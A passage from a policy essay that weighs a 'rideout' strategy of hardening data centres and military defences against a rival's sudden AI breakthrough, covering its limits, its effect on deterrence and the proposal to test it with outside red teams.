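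If the belief is false, the country has still bought sturdier data centres and better defences, which are useful anyway. If it is true but the change takes several years, the same measures make a rival's first strike less attractive and give the government time to adapt. These measures also reduce the pressure to attack first, because a state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force.

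Rideout is weakest in the case that most worries people who believe AI will be decisive. A government cannot prepare a specific counter to a weapon nobody has imagined, and if AI improved enormously within months, the defences would not arrive in time. Rideout also does little to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, because it does not change the pace of development. Finally, it depends on the American armed forces fielding countermeasures quickly, and the record of their drone programmes gives little reason to expect that.

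Hardening data centres against sabotage also has an uncertain effect on rivals. It protects a cautious project and a bid for domination equally well, and China could not easily tell which the United States was pursuing. If fear of sabotage stops states from seeking a monopoly, as Hendrycks and his co-authors think, hardening one side's laboratories weakens that restraint. The Cold War became more stable when both superpowers could survive a first strike, so the United States might have to accept, or even welcome, Chinese laboratories that it could not disable.

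"Resilient" also doesn't define how much protection is enough, so an agency could use the word to justify almost any budget, as the RAF did with "enough bombers". The government could prevent this by specifying which attacks its laboratories and command networks must survive and how quickly they must recover, then letting outsiders with the newest AI models try to break them.
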